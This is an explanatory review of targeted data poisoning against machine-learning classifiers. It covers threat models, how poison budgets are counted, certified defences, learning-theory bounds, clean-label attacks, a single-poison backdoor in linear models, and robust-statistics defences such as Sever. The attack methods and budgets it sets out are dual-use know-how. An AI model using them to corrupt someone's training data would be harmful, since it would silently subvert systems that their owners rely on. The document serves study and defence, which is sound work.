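# Data poisoning aimed at a single prediction: how many training points it takes and which defences work

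## What the attack is and how its size is counted

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how to label new inputs. An attacker who can add examples to the training set, or alter a few of them, has some influence over the labels the trained classifier gives. In *targeted* data poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong label to a single input, the target, and to behave normally on all other inputs.

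Spam filtering is an everyday example. A filter learns from the messages that users keep and those they mark as spam, and its owner retrains it as mail comes in. Suppose a fraudster has written a particular email and needs the filter to pass it. The fraudster first sends the organisation a run of innocuous messages with much the same wording. Users keep them, the next round of training treats them as legitimate mail, and the fraudulent email then reaches the inbox. The same method can also block legitimate mail. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe a firm that floods a customer with spam containing a competitor's name, until the customer's filter bins the competitor's real promotions. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues carried out a blocking attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, and kept victims from receiving specific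 emails.

### Related attacks

A poisoner changes the training data but not the target input. In an evasion attack, the attacker edits the input at test time until the unaltered model gets it wrong. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, note that evasion is not always possible. A retailer who wants a competitor's email marked as spam cannot rewrite that email, and someone facing a camera at a staffed security desk has little opportunity to alter the picture.

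Other poisoning attacks aim to lower a model's overall accuracy. Nelson and colleagues also did this, and made SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of the training messages. The owner of a spam filter notices when it becomes useless, but has almost nothing to notice when it misjudges one email. When Shafahi and colleagues poisoned a classifier of dog and fish photographs, its accuracy on the test images fell by 0.2% on average, from 99.5%.

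In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model associates a pattern, called the trigger, with a chosen label, and later adds the trigger to any input they want misclassified. This requires access both during training and at test time. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) excludes backdoor attacks because their difficulty depends largely on the choice of trigger and much less on the target. For the same reason, backdoor experiments can't be used to determine how many poisoned training points it would take to change the prediction on an unmodified input.

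### The threat model

Researchers have to decide what their imagined attacker knows. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker typically collects similar data, trains a stand-in model, crafts poisons against it and hopes they also work on the real system. Xu and colleagues give their attacker the clean training data, the network's architecture and the training scheme in order to measure the strongest possible threat, since attacks crafted on a stand-in are much less effective. The attacker in the experiments of Shafahi and colleagues has never seen the training data but knows the network and its weights. This is plausible because developers often build on the same few public networks.

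In all these versions the attacker knows the target in advance. Classical learning theory assumes that the test example is independent of the training data, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) points out that an attacker who chooses poisoned points based on the target breaks that assumption.

Threat models also differ in what the attacker may change. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who can only flip labels, and who knows what family of models the victim uses but not the loss function or the training procedure. In a clean-label attack, every poison must carry the label that a careful human would give it, so the attacker alters the content of the examples instead and keeps the changes too small to see. Outsiders can therefore carry out the attack by posting correctly labelled images on the web and waiting for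 someone to scrape them. The most permissive threat models allow any insertion, removal or alteration. All of these threat models set a budget, which is the maximum number of examples the attacker may insert, remove or alter.

An attack can count as successful if the model gives any wrong answer on the target, or only if it gives one specific wrong answer, called the adversarial label. Xu and colleagues require the specific label and note that this is the stricter test. The two tests are the same when there are only two classes. With ten classes, an attacker who accepts any error can aim for the easiest of the nine wrong answers, so they never need more poisons than they would for a given adversarial label, and may need considerably fewer.

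### The attacker's problem on two levels

The attack has a standard form as an optimisation problem inside another one. On the inner level the victim trains a model in the usual way, by finding the weights that minimise the loss (a measure of error) on whatever training set is at hand. On the outer level the attacker picks the poisons, looking ahead to the weights that this training will produce, so that the resulting model errs on the target. Lightly adapted from Xu and colleagues:

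$$\min_{P}\ \ell\big((x_t, y_{\text{adv}});\, w^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\ \ell(D_P;\, w)$$

Here $P$ is a set of poisons within the budget, $D_P$ is the training set after the attacker inserts them, $x_t$ is the target, $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial label, $w$ stands for the model's weights and $\ell$ for the loss. Some versions, including the one in the survey by Cinà and colleagues, add a term to the outer line that penalises higher loss on other inputs.

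$P$ affects the outer line of the formula only through $w^*$, so in principle the attacker would have to retrain the whole model to learn the effect of changing one poison slightly. Working attacks use shortcuts, such as assuming that most of the network stays fixed.

That assumption can hold in transfer learning, where the victim takes a network already trained on a large dataset, keeps its features, and trains only the last layer (or a few layers) on new data. The features are the numerical representation that the network computes just before its final classification layer, and the space of possible features is called feature space. If the features stay fixed, an attacker who has a copy of the network can work out beforehand where each poison will be relative to the target in feature space. In training from scratch, the victim starts with random weights and trains all of them on data that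 includes the poisons. The features change during this training, so a poison that was next to the target in the attacker's copy may end up somewhere else in the victim's network.

Shafahi and colleagues needed one poisoned training point per target when the victim retrained only the last layer, and about 50 for a less reliable attack when the victim retrained every layer. The two experiments also used different networks and datasets. In the second, the victim still started from pretrained weights, so the figure of 50 does not apply to training from scratch.

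### Counting the poisons

Some authors give the budget as a number of examples and others as a share of the training set. The same share can mean very different numbers of examples, depending on the size of the training set. Xu and colleagues use a default budget of 1%. That is 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, but 25 in their transfer-learning experiments, where the victim trains on 250 images per class, 2,500 in all. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to. In a collection of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images.

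The share of poisoned points is the informative measure when the poisons have to outweigh the clean data as a whole. When they only have to outweigh the clean data near the target, the informative measure is their absolute number, and adding clean data elsewhere does not make the attack harder.

An attacker can either insert poisons alongside the clean data, which makes the training set larger, or replace clean examples with poisons, which keeps its size constant. Outsiders can usually only insert. Yet most experiments on targeted attacks use replacement because, as Xu and colleagues explain, adding faint noise to images already in the set keeps the classes balanced. They also note that replacement is the easier attack, since it removes clean data that would have counteracted the poisons. The choice barely changes the poisoned share of the training set. In CIFAR-10, 500 poisons make up 1%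 of the set with replacement and 0.99% with insertion.

The counting convention matters more for certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) measures an attack by the number of examples that appear in either the clean or the poisoned training set but not both. Each insertion or removal counts as one, and each altered or relabelled example counts as two, because the old version is removed and a new one added. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) counts an alteration as one. A certificate for a budget of nine therefore covers nine insertions but only four replacements on the first convention, and nine of either on the second. Anyone comparing certified numbers across papers has to convert them to the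 same convention first.

### An example with five neighbours

The calculation can be done by hand for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training examples and labels a new input by majority vote among the $k$ stored examples closest to it. Suppose that $k = 5$, there are two classes, and all five of the target's neighbours have the correct label. The attacker inserts three copies of the target with the wrong label. These copies are at distance zero from the target, so they replace the three furthest of the original neighbours, and the vote becomes three to two for the wrong label.

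Two copies would have left it at three to two for the correct one. No cleverer pair of changes does better. Jia and colleagues prove that if the winning label has $s_a$ votes and the runner-up $s_b$, the prediction survives any

$$\left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

insertions, removals or alterations (their theorem has a small extra term for breaking ties, which makes no difference here). With five votes to none this gives $3 - 1 = 2$. Two changes can never flip the answer and three can, so the number for this target is exactly three.

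This calculation does not depend on the size of the dataset. Three poisons are 0.3% of a training set of a thousand and 0.0003% of a training set of a million, and they work equally well in both. The attacker could also have relabelled three of the five neighbours, which Jia and colleagues would count as three changes and Levine and Feizi as six.

The example assumes that $k$ stays at five. In practice, people often tune $k$ on the training data, and Li, Wang and Wang (2023) show in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* that this gives an attacker a second way to change the prediction. A poisoned point far from the target can change the tuned $k$ from three to five, for example, and the votes of the two extra neighbours can change the result.

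It depends more on mislabelling. A clean-label attacker cannot insert a copy of the target under the wrong label, and instead needs three genuine examples of the other class that are closer to the target than its third-nearest correct neighbour. For a typical photograph of a fish, no genuine photograph of a dog is nearly that close when distance is measured pixel by pixel. In a neural network's feature space, a photograph of a dog can be that close, because changes too faint to see can move an image a long way. The size of the dataset does matter here, since the correct neighbours in a larger dataset tend to lie closer to the target, which leaves less room for the attacker's examples to be closer still.

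### Upper and lower bounds

In the five-neighbour example, the attack uses exactly as many points as the proof shows are necessary. This is rare, because the attack and the certificate are usually for different models.

A successful attack with $n$ poisons gives an upper bound on the number needed to change that prediction against that training procedure, since fewer might have been enough. Attack designers seldom look for the minimum. They fix a budget, often 1%, and report how often they succeed. Cinà and colleagues remark that feature collision, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, does not minimise the number of poisons. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better attack might have worked with the same budget.

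A certificate gives a lower bound on the number of changes an attacker needs. If the largest budget it covers for a prediction, the certified radius, is $r$, then an attacker needs at least $r + 1$ changes, whatever the method and however much the attacker knows. The proof holds only for the defended model. Levine and Feizi certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine insertions or removals, but for a collection of models that are trained on separate parts of the data and decide by vote. Their certificate doesn't apply to an ordinary network trained on all the data at once, so it doesn't rule out that a single poison is enough against such a network. The 500 poisons of Xu and colleagues are an upper bound for undefended networks, on the targets where the attack succeeded. Because the two figures describe different models, they can't be combined into a range for CIFAR-10.

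A guarantee that a model will stay accurate on average despite a given share of bad data is even weaker for this purpose, because a model that is right on 99% of inputs can still be wrong on the one the attacker chose. Levine and Feizi therefore distinguish theorems that give such guarantees from certificates.

Closing the gap requires both bounds for the same model, and nearest-neighbour classifiers are among the few models for which anyone has computed both at scale. Li and colleagues start from a training set that may already contain up to $n$ poisons and ask whether deleting up to $n$ examples could change the prediction. Trying every combination is impractical, since a set of 60,000 examples has about 1.8 billion pairs alone. Their program first looks for a quick proof that no such deletion changes the prediction. If it fails to find one, it searches a much smaller list of promising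 deletions for one that does. On CIFAR-10 with $n = 150$, it determined for every test case whether such a deletion exists. The method of Jia and colleagues, which can only prove that none exists, did so for 10% of the test cases.

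## What learning theory proves about the number needed

The calculation for nearest neighbours works because the attacker and the analyst both know exactly how the victim will classify the target. Learning theorists drop that assumption. They let the victim use any training method and ask how often an attacker with a given budget beats even the best one. An attack that works in this setting works against every possible defence, which no experiment could establish. However, most of the theorems concern the worst possible data and ignore constant factors, so they are better at showing how the number of poisons grows or shrinks than at giving the number itself.

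### The model, step by step

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* sets out the attack as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of labelled examples, with two possible labels.
2. The victim collects a training sample of $N$ examples from this distribution. The target and its true label come independently from the same distribution.
3. The attacker looks at both the sample and the target, and replaces up to a share $\eta$ of the sample with any examples under any labels.
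4. The victim, who does not know the target, trains on the result.
5. The attacker wins if the trained classifier gives the target the wrong label.

The budget is therefore $\eta N$ poisons, and each replacement counts once. Neither side has any limit on computing power.

The error in these theorems is the probability that the attacker wins, averaged over random samples and targets. If it is 1%, roughly one target in a hundred is open to attack, and the rest may be completely safe. The attacker may use different poisons for each target.

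The error depends on how rich the victim's set of possible classifiers is. Theorists measure this richness by the VC dimension, $d$, which is the largest number of points that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can label three points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. For linear classifiers on $q$ features, $d = q + 1$.

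### When a perfect classifier exists

The easier case is when some classifier in the set makes no mistakes on clean data. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021), proved that the victim's error then still goes to zero as the sample grows, as long as the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the sample. For example, the budget might rise from 100 poisons among 10,000 examples (1%) to 1,000 among a million (0.1%). This guarantee fails if the budget stays at a fixed share of the sample. The attacker can then potentially push the error to one for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin.

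Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that when an attacker can corrupt a fixed share $\eta$ of the training data, the lowest achievable error is of order $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. An error near one is therefore possible only when $d$ is at least of order $1/\eta$, which for linear classifiers means very many features.

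The victim reaches this rate by splitting the sample into about $7\eta N$ parts, training a classifier on each and taking a majority vote, much as in the defence of Levine and Feizi. With 50,000 examples and $\eta = 0.1\%$, the attacker has 50 poisons and the victim trains 350 classifiers on about 143 examples each. The poisons can spoil at most 50 classifiers, a seventh of the total. To win the vote on a target, the attacker therefore needs more than a third of the classifiers to get it wrong without being poisoned. A good training method errs at a rate of order $d$ divided by the number of clean examples. Each part has about $1/(7\eta)$ examples, so each unpoisoned classifier errs at a rate of order $d\eta$. The share of targets that more than a third of the classifiers get wrong is at most three times that rate, which is still of order $d\eta$.

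No method can beat this by more than a constant factor, because the attacker can choose a distribution with one very common input and $d - 1$ rare ones. Each rare input has probability $\eta/2$ and a label independent of the others. In the example with 50,000 training points, a rare input appears about 25 times, and the attacker's 50 poisons are usually enough to overwrite every appearance. The sample then contains no information about that input's label, so the victim can only guess. Together, the rare inputs make up $(d-1)\eta/2$ of all targets, and the victim gets a constant fraction of them wrong.

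### When the labels are noisy

Real data often contain inputs that no classifier in the set gets right every time. The victim then aims to do nearly as well as the best classifier in the set, and theorists measure the excess error, which is the victim's error under attack minus that classifier's error on clean data. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* finds that the lowest achievable excess error is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. In any case of interest $d\eta$ is below one, so its square root is larger, and the attacker does more damage with the same budget than when some classifier in the set makes no errors.

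The square root comes from a single-coin game that Hanneke and colleagues introduced. All inputs are identical, and each label is the toss of a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability $p$. The victim sees $N$ tosses, but the attacker has altered up to a share $\eta$ of them. The victim must then guess one more toss, which the attacker has already seen. Without an attacker, the victim estimates $p$ and guesses the more likely side.

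Let $F(p)$ be the probability that the victim guesses heads after seeing clean tosses from a coin with bias $p$. A competent victim nearly always guesses tails when $p$ is well below one half and heads when it is well above, so $F$ has to climb from near 0 to near 1 somewhere around the middle. The attacker chooses a coin in the steepest part of the climb. If the toss to be guessed is heads, the attacker alters the sample so that it looks like the work of a coin with bias $p - \eta$. If it is tails, the attacker imitates a coin with bias $p + \eta$. Either disguise takes changes to a share $\eta$ of the tosses on average, and the victim has no way to see through it. The victim's error is then

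$$p\,\bigl(1 - F(p-\eta)\bigr) + (1-p)\,F(p+\eta),$$

and a little algebra shows that this exceeds the optimum, $\min(p, 1-p)$, by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[F(p+\eta) - F(p-\eta)\bigr].$$

Suppose $\eta = 1\%$ and $F$ rises only between $p = 0.4$ and $p = 0.6$. This range contains ten steps of width 0.02, so $F$ rises by about 0.1 on at least one of them, where the attacker gains an excess error of about 0.05.

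The victim can spread the climb over a wider range, but will then often guess the less likely side even on clean data. If the range has width $w$, the attack increases the victim's error by about $\eta/w$, and these guesses increase it by about $w$. Both increases are about $\sqrt{\eta}$ when $w = \sqrt{\eta}$, and no choice of $w$ makes both smaller than that.

With $d$ unrelated coins, each makes up only $1/d$ of the sample. The attacker knows which coin the target is and spends the whole budget on it, so the poisoned share of that coin's tosses is $d\eta$, and the excess error rises to order $\sqrt{d\eta}$. (The full proof draws the biases of the coins independently at random, so that the victim learns nothing about one coin by studying the others.)

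### Why the victim has to randomise

A victim that always gives the same answer to the same sample can't keep its chance of error from rising steeply as poisons are added. Suppose the victim guesses whichever side of a fair coin came up more often. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, and in half of all cases the majority is already the one the attacker wants. Altering at most 100 tosses therefore makes the victim wrong about 98% of the time. With a million tosses, it takes 1,000 alterations to get the same result. The number of poisons needed grows with the square root of the sample size, so their share of the sample falls from 1% to 0.1%.

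Hanneke and colleagues state that an attacker can force any deterministic method to an error of at least twice the optimum, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* describes the same result as an error close to one. The two statements agree because the proof uses fair coins, for which the optimal error is one half and twice the optimum is one. The attacker in the proof therefore raises the error by about one half, a much larger penalty than doubling an optimal error of 1%.

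A randomising victim can avoid this by drawing about $1/\eta$ tosses at random from the sample and taking the majority. For $\eta = 1\%$ that is 100 tosses, about one of them poisoned. Altering one toss changes the majority of 100 only when the count is nearly tied, which happens about 8% of the time with a fair coin. This is close to $\sqrt{\eta} = 0.1$, as is the added error from judging the coin by only 100 tosses.

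Small random samples do not give the same protection for richer sets of classifiers, where a few changes can alter the trained classifier a great deal. The method that does work picks a classifier at random from a finite list, and favours those that make few mistakes on the sample. If the list has $M$ classifiers and $L(h)$ is the share of the sample that classifier $h$ gets wrong, the victim picks $h$ with probability proportional to

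$$e^{-t L(h)}, \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{\log M}{\eta}}.$$

The poisons can change each $L(h)$ by at most $\eta$, so they change any of these probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{2t\eta} = e^{2\sqrt{\eta \log M}}$, which is close to one when $\eta$ is small. On average, the classifier the victim picks is at most $\sqrt{\eta \log M}$ worse on the sample than the best on the list. For an infinite set of classifiers, the victim first makes a finite list that represents the set well, and $d$ replaces $\log M$, up to logarithmic factors.

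The protection can survive even if the attacker learns the victim's random numbers in advance and can therefore predict the victim's answer. The victim can draw one random number between 0 and 1 and answer "heads" if it is below the probability that the method assigns to heads. The attacker can shift that probability only slightly, so knowing the random number helps only when it is close enough to the probability for that shift to change the answer.

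### What the rates amount to

With $d = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1\%$, and ignoring constants, the error is about 0.01 when a perfect classifier exists, and the excess error is about 0.1 when none does. With the same $d$ and 50,000 training examples, the victim can tolerate about 500 poisons if the error must stay within 10% and a perfect classifier exists, but only about 50 if none exists and the excess error must stay within 10%.

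More data does not help if the attacker's share of it stays the same. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that for every training method there is a single distribution on which the attacker can cause excess error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ at infinitely many sample sizes.

The constants are too loose to treat these figures as predictions. At $d = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1\%$, the proved lower limits are about 0.0003 for the error in the clean case and 0.003 for the excess in the noisy one. The proved upper limit on the excess is $36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\log(e/d\eta)$, which comes to about 20, although the excess can never be more than one. The limit falls below one only when fewer than about one example in two million is poisoned. The rates themselves are uninformative when $d\eta$ is large. A linear classifier that separates two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs by their 3,072 pixel values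 has $d = 3{,}073$, so at a budget of 0.1%, $d\eta$ is about three and neither rate rules out an attack on every target. Both rates are for the worst distribution, though, and real photographs may be much harder to attack.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a more useful kind of limit, specific to one target in one task. For a given target, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some training method predicts the target's most likely label with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that no defence trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than order $N/n$ poisons. If it holds, an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce any method to the accuracy of a blind guess with that many insertions and removals on average. The conjecture excludes methods that ignore their training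 data, such as a program that always answers "cat", because poisoning cannot affect them.

The reasoning is that a victim needs $n$ examples to learn the answer, and once one example in $n$ is poisoned, a typical batch of $n$ contains at least one poisoned example. Wang and colleagues proved the relation in two toy tasks at opposite ends of the range.

The easy task has $k$ clean clusters of inputs, each with its own label. The victim can already tell the clusters apart and only has to learn their labels, so on the order of $k$ examples are enough. The attacker swaps the target's label with another one throughout the training set. This fools any method that learns from labels, because the poisoned data look exactly like clean data from a task in which the two labels are reversed. With 50,000 examples in ten equal clusters, the swap changes 10,000 labels. If the victim simply takes the most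 common label in each cluster, the attacker only needs to relabel just over half of the target's cluster, which is still about 2,500 examples.

The hard task has $m$ inputs whose labels are unrelated, so the victim can only memorise them. It needs on the order of $m$ examples to have a good chance of seeing the target. If there are 5,000 inputs and 50,000 examples, each input appears about ten times, and the attacker only has to remove the ten or so examples of the target. That is about a thousandth of the changes needed in the easy task with a training set of the same size.

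Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument. Suppose the target's correct answer differs between two data distributions, and let $\delta$ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The victim needs at least order $1/\delta$ examples to tell the distributions apart, and the attacker can make a sample from one look exactly like a sample from the other by changing $\delta N$ of its $N$ examples on average. If $\delta$ is 1%, the victim needs at least about 100 clean examples, and changing an average of 500 examples out of 50,000 is enough for the attacker.

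They apply this to data in which each class forms a round, normally distributed cloud and the correct label is that of the nearest centre. The attacker moves the cloud of the second-nearest class until its centre is closer to the target than the correct one. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, this takes about 1,900 altered examples if the second centre starts one standard deviation further from the target than the correct one, and about 200 if it starts only a tenth of a standard deviation further. Attacking a target near a boundary between classes therefore takes fewer altered examples, which an average over all targets would hide. Wang and colleagues make the same point about handwritten digits, where a 1 is usually easier to recognise than an 8.

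Beyond these cases the relation is a conjecture, and the case of the clouds already casts doubt on it. The proof shows that the victim needs at least a certain number of clean examples. When two clouds overlap heavily, the true number is larger, so the conjectured limit $N/n$ falls below the number of changes that the attack uses. The coin game shows the same problem. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a victim who goes by the majority needs about 4,100 clean tosses to guess heads nine times in ten. With a million tosses, $N/n$ is about 240, but the attacker has to turn about 10,000 of the roughly 510,000 heads into tails to make either majority equally likely. The gap widens as the coin gets closer to fair. With noisy labels, then, the conjecture can hold only if the constant hidden in "order $N/n$" may depend on the task. It is better supported where labels are clean, as in the two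 toy tasks. The claim that partition voting is a near-optimal defence assumes the conjecture, so the same caution applies to it.

### Poisons with correct labels

The attackers discussed so far can all use false labels. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can only add correctly labelled examples, but can add any number of them. The paper assumes that a perfect classifier exists, because otherwise it is unclear what a correct label would be.

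Adding correctly labelled examples to the training set cannot raise the overall error much, but it can cause an error on a chosen target. Whether it does depends on how the victim picks among classifiers that fit the data equally well. Suppose that the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the victim is looking for an interval of positive inputs, and every input is actually negative. One victim chooses the longest interval that contains no negative example. The attacker adds negative examples everywhere except in the gap around the target, until that gap is the longest one left and the victim labels the target positive. This attack works on every target outside the training set, but a typical target takes about as many poisons as there are clean examples. Another victim chooses the shortest interval that covers the positive examples. Here there are none, so it labels every input negative. Even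 when there are positive examples, adding correct ones never makes this victim mislabel an input it had labelled correctly.

The cautious rule also works for rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides. Blum and colleagues use a general bound under which about 15,000 clean examples are enough to keep the share of attackable targets below 1%, with 95% confidence, however many correctly labelled poisons the attacker adds.

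For linear classifiers, no rule works in general. In one counterexample, a plane cuts a sphere, and all the training examples lie on the circle where they meet and are positive. The target is another point on this circle. The attacker draws a second circle of the same size on the sphere, touching the first only at the target, and adds as many negative examples there as the victim has positive ones. These labels are correct because the second circle lies on the other side of the plane. The victim cannot tell which circle marks the true boundary. Since the target lies on both, the victim is wrong half the time, however large the sample.

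This attack needs examples right on the boundary. Linear classifiers become learnable again if there is a margin, meaning an empty strip around the boundary. Blum and colleagues' method covers the space with balls too small to reach across the strip, and gives each target the label of a training example in the same ball. If the poisons also stay out of the strip, any poison in the target's ball has the correct label for that target. However, the victim may need an enormous amount of data, because the number of balls can be as high as $(2/\gamma)^q$ for a margin of $\gamma$ and $q$ features. With $\gamma = 1/8$, that is 256 balls for two features and about a trillion for ten.

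Blum and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed must sometimes grow exponentially with the number of features, $q$. For a margin of 1/8, there are distributions on which every method needs at least $e^{(q-1)/128}/(192\varepsilon)$ examples to keep the share of attackable targets below $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this lower bound is about 1,300 examples with 1,000 features and about 14 billion with 3,072.

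These attackers have unlimited poisons. The result most relevant to small budgets concerns the support vector machine, a standard method that places a linear boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Random examples in high dimensions tend to be far apart, so the attacker can place one correctly labelled negative example closer to a positive target than any positive example in the sample is. The support vector machine then labels the target negative. On a distribution that Blum and colleagues construct, with 3,072 features, the victim would need more than three billion clean examples to keep this attack from working on more than 1% of targets. A single clean-label poison can therefore be enough despite a large training set and a wide margin, at least for one popular method on unfavourable data.

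If the attacker can add $t$ correctly labelled poisons, the victim can again split the data and take a vote, this time among $10t + 1$ classifiers. The number of examples needed is of order $dt/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms, and for some sets of classifiers no method can manage with fewer. With $d = 10$, $t = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this is 50,000 examples, ignoring constants. The trade-off is the same as the $d\eta$ rate for attackers who can mislabel points, so forcing the attacker to use correct labels does not improve the victim's rate in the worst case.

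### One poison and a trigger

In backdoor attacks, one poisoned example can be enough under much weaker assumptions about the data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this for linear regression and linear classification in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*. Their attacker looks for a direction in feature space along which the clean data hardly vary, and inserts one example far out in that direction with the desired label.

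The simplest case is a regression in which the clean data do not vary along this direction at all. Training then sets the model's weight $a$ in that direction on the strength of the poison alone, against a penalty that keeps weights small. If the poison has length $s$ and label 1, and $C$ is the importance of fitting the data relative to the penalty, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + \tfrac{C}{2}(1 - as)^2,$$

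and the model's output for the poison is

$$as = \frac{Cs^2}{1 + Cs^2}.$$

With $C = 1$ and $s = 3$, the output is 0.9. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula because no clean example affects the model in this direction. At test time, the attacker can get the output they want from any input by adding a large enough step in the same direction.

The attacker does not need to see the training data, but the proof assumes they know the number of examples and the mean and variance of the data's total length along the chosen direction. They must also be able to make the poison as long as the theorem requires, and the required length grows with the amount of clean data in that direction. The trigger depends on the trained model too, because the attacker scales the added step by the model's outputs.

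Peinemann and colleagues also prove that when the clean data have no component in the chosen direction, the poisoned and clean models give identical answers on every clean input, including an unaltered target.

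## What breakdown points and influence functions imply for one prediction

Peinemann and colleagues need only one poisoned example because ordinary training doesn't limit how much a single example can change a model. An average has the same weakness, which statisticians measure in two ways. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. The influence function is the rate at which an estimate changes as one data point is given slightly more weight.

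### The breakdown point

Hampel introduced the breakdown point around 1970, and Donoho and Huber simplified it for finite samples in the early 1980s, according to Davies and Gather (2005). Let $T(X)$ be an estimate from a sample $X$ of $n$ values, and let an attacker add a set $Y$ of $m$ values. The breakdown point is

$$\varepsilon^*(T, X) = \min\left\{\frac{m}{n+m} \;:\; \sup_{|Y| = m} \bigl|T(X \cup Y) - T(X)\bigr| = \infty\right\}.$$

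(In a second version the attacker replaces $m$ of the values, and the share is $m/n$.)

Adding a value $y$ to $n$ values with mean $\bar{x}$ shifts the mean by $(y - \bar{x})/(n+1)$. One added value can therefore move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$, or about 1% for a sample of 100. The median stays within the range of the clean data until the attacker has added as many values as there were to begin with, so its breakdown point is one half. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that the breakdown point is also one half for every estimate that minimises a sum of symmetric penalties on the distances to the data, provided that the slope of the penalty never falls and has an upper limit. This result excludes the mean because the mean minimises squared distances, whose slope has no upper limit.

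### A target between two classes

Consider a classifier with one feature. Class A has 100 training points placed symmetrically around 0. Class B has 100 points spread evenly from 3 to 5, so its mean is 4. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two means, at 2, and labels everything below the boundary A. The target lies at 1.5 and belongs to A.

Suppose the attacker can only add points labelled B. The boundary has to fall below 1.5, so the mean of B has to fall below 3. With $m$ poisons at the value $v$, that mean is $(400 + mv)/(100 + m)$, which is below 3 when

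$$m > \frac{100}{3 - v}.$$

If the values have no limit, one poison at −98 is enough. If the poisons can be no lower than −2, the attacker needs 21 poisons. If they can be no lower than 2, so that they could pass for outlying members of B, the attacker needs 101.

Suppose the classifier uses medians instead of means. The boundary again starts at 2, but the attacker now needs 100 poisons, however far out they lie. With 99, the median of B is still its lowest clean point. The change raises the number of poisons needed from 1 to 100 if the attacker can choose any values, but makes no real difference if the poisons must stay at 2 or above.

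The median protects this target well because the target is far from the boundary. Each poison placed below B's clean points lowers B's median by 0.01 and the boundary by 0.005. A target at 1.9 flips after 21 poisons, and one at 1.99 flips after three. The breakdown point is one half in every case. It rules out unlimited movement of the boundary, but an attack on a nearby target needs only a small movement.

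### The influence function

Hampel's other measure deals with small movements. If the data come from a distribution $F$, and $\delta_x$ stands for a distribution with all its weight on the point $x$, the influence function is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\bigl((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\bigr) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the mean $\mu$ it is $x - \mu$, which has no limit. For the median $M$ it is

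$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(x - M)}{2f(M)},$$

where $f(M)$ is the density of the data at the median. Class B has a density of one half, so the influence is −1 for any poison below the median. A poison at −2 has an influence of −6 on the mean, and one at −98 has an influence of −102. Dividing these figures by the 100 points of the class gives roughly the shift from one poison.

The density in the formula matters because the median can move a long way through a region with little data. Suppose half of B's points lie at 3 and half at 5. The median is still 4 and its breakdown point is still one half, the highest possible, but a single poison below 3 now moves the median to 3 and the boundary to 1.5. This flips the prediction for a target at 1.6.

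### Robust estimates in many dimensions

Real classifiers have many features, and taking the median of each one separately works badly. An attacker with 1% of the points in a class like B can lower the median of every feature by about 0.01. With 3,072 features, this moves the vector of medians by $0.01\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.55.

In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath and others published one of the first two practical methods for estimating a mean in many dimensions without this accumulation of errors. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to training in general. Sever trains a model in the ordinary way, then computes each example's gradient, which is the direction and strength of that example's pull on the weights. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. Examples that pull unusually hard along this direction are suspect, because poisons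 can only move the weights far if they pull hard in the same direction. Sever removes some of the most suspect examples at random and retrains, repeating until the gradients no longer vary too much.

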